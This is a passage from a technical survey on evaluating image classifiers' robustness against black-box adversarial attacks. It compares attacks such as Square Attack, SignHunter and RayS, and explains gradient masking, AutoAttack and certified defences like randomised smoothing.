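Suya and colleagues also recommend harder tests, such as targeted attacks, tight norm limits and adversarially trained models, because nearly every attack succeeds in easy tests. *RobustBlack* tests the effect of adversarial training by running 13 attacks on two ResNet-50s, only one of which had that training. Since the models share an architecture, any difference in an attack's results is more likely to come from the training.

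### Rankings across many attacks

*BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compares 29 query-based attacks from 2017 to 2023 in a shared code base. Its ImageNet tests use one image from each of the thousand classes. Square Attack was the best score-based random search, and RayS was the best label-only one. The best attacks overall were MCG with scores and CISA with labels only, and both use surrogate models.

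The surrogate attacks' lead depends on the norm limit. At an l∞ limit of 1/255, MCG and Square Attack tied for the highest success rate on the ResNet-50, at 31%. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of the images, and every other score-based attack succeeded on all of them. Comparing attacks at either extreme would show little difference between some that perform quite differently at the limits in between.

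Zheng and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test on five random sets of 1,000 pictures, and the ranking stayed the same. But results varied a lot between pictures, even within a class. Some pictures resisted every attack or took very many queries, and plots of the model's decisions suggest that these lie far from the decision boundary.

Zheng and colleagues found that ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 were harder to attack than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 for most methods. They measured difficulty by dividing the mean number of queries over successful runs by the success rate, which leaves out the queries used in failed runs. In the l2 test on Inception v3, this ratio would be 1,009 for SimBA-DCT and 1,184 for Square Attack, so SimBA-DCT would wrongly appear more efficient, as it does with the plain mean. Counting 10,000 queries for each failure, SimBA-DCT actually uses about 6,160 queries per success and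 Square Attack about 1,860. The finding about newer networks is plausible, but success rates at a fixed budget would be stronger evidence.

Adversarial training shows the problem most clearly. Zheng and colleagues found that successful attacks on adversarially trained ResNets took about as many queries as those on an ordinary ResNet-50, but far fewer attacks succeeded. Someone who looked only at the query average would conclude that adversarial training had no effect. Random input noise mostly raised the number of queries and reduced the success rate much less. In these targeted l∞ tests, MCG lost only 10 to 15% of its success rate against the defences. Among label-only attacks, RayS and a similar random search, SFA, still succeeded on more than 70% of the images against every defence, while OPT and Sign-OPT often failed on every image.

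The 2026 results in earlier sections don't show a clear successor to Square Attack. RIBA was clearly faster on only one of three networks. A gradient estimator did better in the diffusion-model experiment, but the attacks there changed a compressed code instead of the pixels. Square Attack is still a sensible baseline for ordinary score-based tests without surrogates. If the tester has suitable surrogates, a comparison should also include an attack that uses them.

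### One network, six estimates of its robustness

An attack can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an image that survives may still have an adversarial version that the attack missed. Andriushchenko and colleagues show how loose this bound can be. They attacked an MNIST network that was adversarially trained against l∞ changes, but limited the attacks' changes in l2 norm. The table gives the network's robust accuracy under each attack. The black-box attacks could make up to 10,000 queries per image.

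| Attack | l2 limit 2.0 | l2 limit 2.5 | l2 limit 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SignHunter | 95.9% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
| SimBA | 87.6% | 75.8% | 58.1% |
| Bandits | 80.1% | 32.4% | 12.5% |
| PGD, 1 run | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 100 restarts | 59.8% | 36.0% | 12.7% |
| Square Attack | 16.7% | 2.4% | 0.6% |

At a limit of 2.0, Square Attack fooled the network on most of the images. A tester who ran only SignHunter at that limit would have reported that the network was very robust.

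SignHunter's neighbourhood explains its failure. It changes all 784 pixels equally, so at an l2 limit of 2.0 each pixel can change by only 2/√784, or about 0.071. The network was trained to resist changes of up to 0.3 at every pixel at once. All of SignHunter's candidates are well within that range, and they would stay within it until the l2 limit reached 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, so more queries would hardly help. Square Attack can concentrate its changes on fewer pixels, for instance by changing 16 pixels by 0.5 each, which also has an l2 length of 2.

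SimBA can make large changes, but it can't undo them and soon reaches the distance limit. Andriushchenko and colleagues used pixel steps of 0.5, so by the earlier formula SimBA could accept only (2/0.5)² = 16 steps within a limit of 2.0.

PGD's problem is gradient masking. Suppose a network ignores any pixel value below 0.3 and responds to the excess above it:

> response = max(0, x − 0.3)

A black pixel has x = 0, and its gradient is 0 because a tiny increase has no effect. PGD therefore doesn't change the pixel, even though raising it to 0.5 would change the response by 0.2, which may be enough to fool the model. Square Attack can find this change because it makes large moves and compares the losses of whole candidates. Restarting PGD helps only if a random starting point has a useful gradient. Bandits has a similar weakness because it estimates gradients from small probes.

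### Checking whether a failure is believable

The MNIST results also contain warning signs that a tester could have noticed without knowing the right answer:

- Raising the l2 limit from 2.0 to 3.0 barely helped SignHunter. A working attack should gain a lot from an allowance half as large again.
- PGD left 79.6% robust accuracy after one run, 67.4% after ten and 59.8% after a hundred. The figure was still falling, so a hundred restarts weren't enough.
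- Square Attack did better than PGD even though it had much less information. This strongly suggests that the gradients are misleading or that the white-box attack has a bug.

Another check is to raise the l∞ limit to 0.5. The attack can then turn every image into the same uniform grey, which a deterministic model always assigns to the same class. True robust accuracy therefore can't be higher than the share of test images in that class, which is about 10% on a balanced ten-class dataset. If an attack leaves accuracy at 40%, it is missing adversarial images that exist. Running the same code on an undefended network is also a useful check, because the attack should succeed quickly there.

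Square Attack can also overstate robustness. On a CIFAR-10 network with logit squeezing and an l∞ limit of 16/255, robust accuracy was 7.2% under Square Attack but 1.7% under PGD with 100 restarts. No attack in these tests was the strongest on every network, so it makes sense to run several and combine their results.

### Square Attack's part in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines several gradient-based attacks with Square Attack and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail on it. Suppose the gradient attacks together fail on 50 of 100 images, Square Attack fails on 53, and both fail on 46. The combined robust accuracy is 46%, which is lower than either result alone and four points below the result for the gradient attacks. A tester can measure this four-point contribution by running Square Attack on only the 50 images that survived the gradient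 attacks.

AutoAttack includes Square Attack mainly to detect gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that in AutoAttack's original tests it did better than the white-box attacks on all nine MNIST models. The defence that averages predictions, which Square Attack broke on ImageNet, did little better on CIFAR-10, where its robust accuracy was 88.4% under PGD but only 15.8% under Square Attack.

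Square Attack probably adds much less to gradient attacks when the model is well trained and its gradients are informative. In Chen and Gu's test on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was about two percentage points higher under Square Attack than under PGD. Square Attack may still succeed on a few images where PGD fails, but it is mostly a safeguard. If it succeeds on many of the images that survived the gradient attacks, the tester should distrust those attacks and design a stronger one for that model.

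AutoAttack can also miss adversarial images, because its Square Attack component depends on scores. RayS, which uses only labels, did better than Square Attack against the feature scattering defence, so it is useful to add an attack like it, especially for models that alter their scores.

### What it takes to establish robustness

A failed search would prove robustness only if it had tried every permitted image. With ordinary image files and an l∞ limit of 4/255, each colour value can take up to nine levels, so a 224 × 224 image has up to 9¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ permitted versions. A search with 10,000 queries tests almost none of them.

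A certificate is a mathematical proof that no image within the norm limit changes the model's answer. The simplest kind uses a bound on how fast the margin can change. If a change of l2 length r can lower the margin by at most K · r, then the answer is safe for every change shorter than

> certified radius = margin / K

With a margin of 0.6 and K = 0.2, the certified radius is 3. The guarantee covers every permitted image, including those that no search would find. But for large networks, the K that can be proved is often so high that the radius is too small to be useful.

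Randomised smoothing, from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), avoids this by certifying a different classifier, which adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image and returns the network's most common answer. If the network gives that answer for a noisy copy with probability at least p, where p is above ½, no change with an l2 length below σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, this limit is 0.64. The guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier, not to the original network, and it holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%, because the tester has to estimate p from samples. The averaging defence that Square Attack broke resembles this method, but its developers had no certificate and relied on PGD to measure its robustness.

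Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, and attacks give an upper bound. If a method certifies 40% of the test images as correct and safe, and the best attack leaves 55% correctly classified, the true figure is between the two. The 15% of images that were neither certified nor fooled are undecided. A stronger attack might fool some of them, and a tighter proof might certify others.
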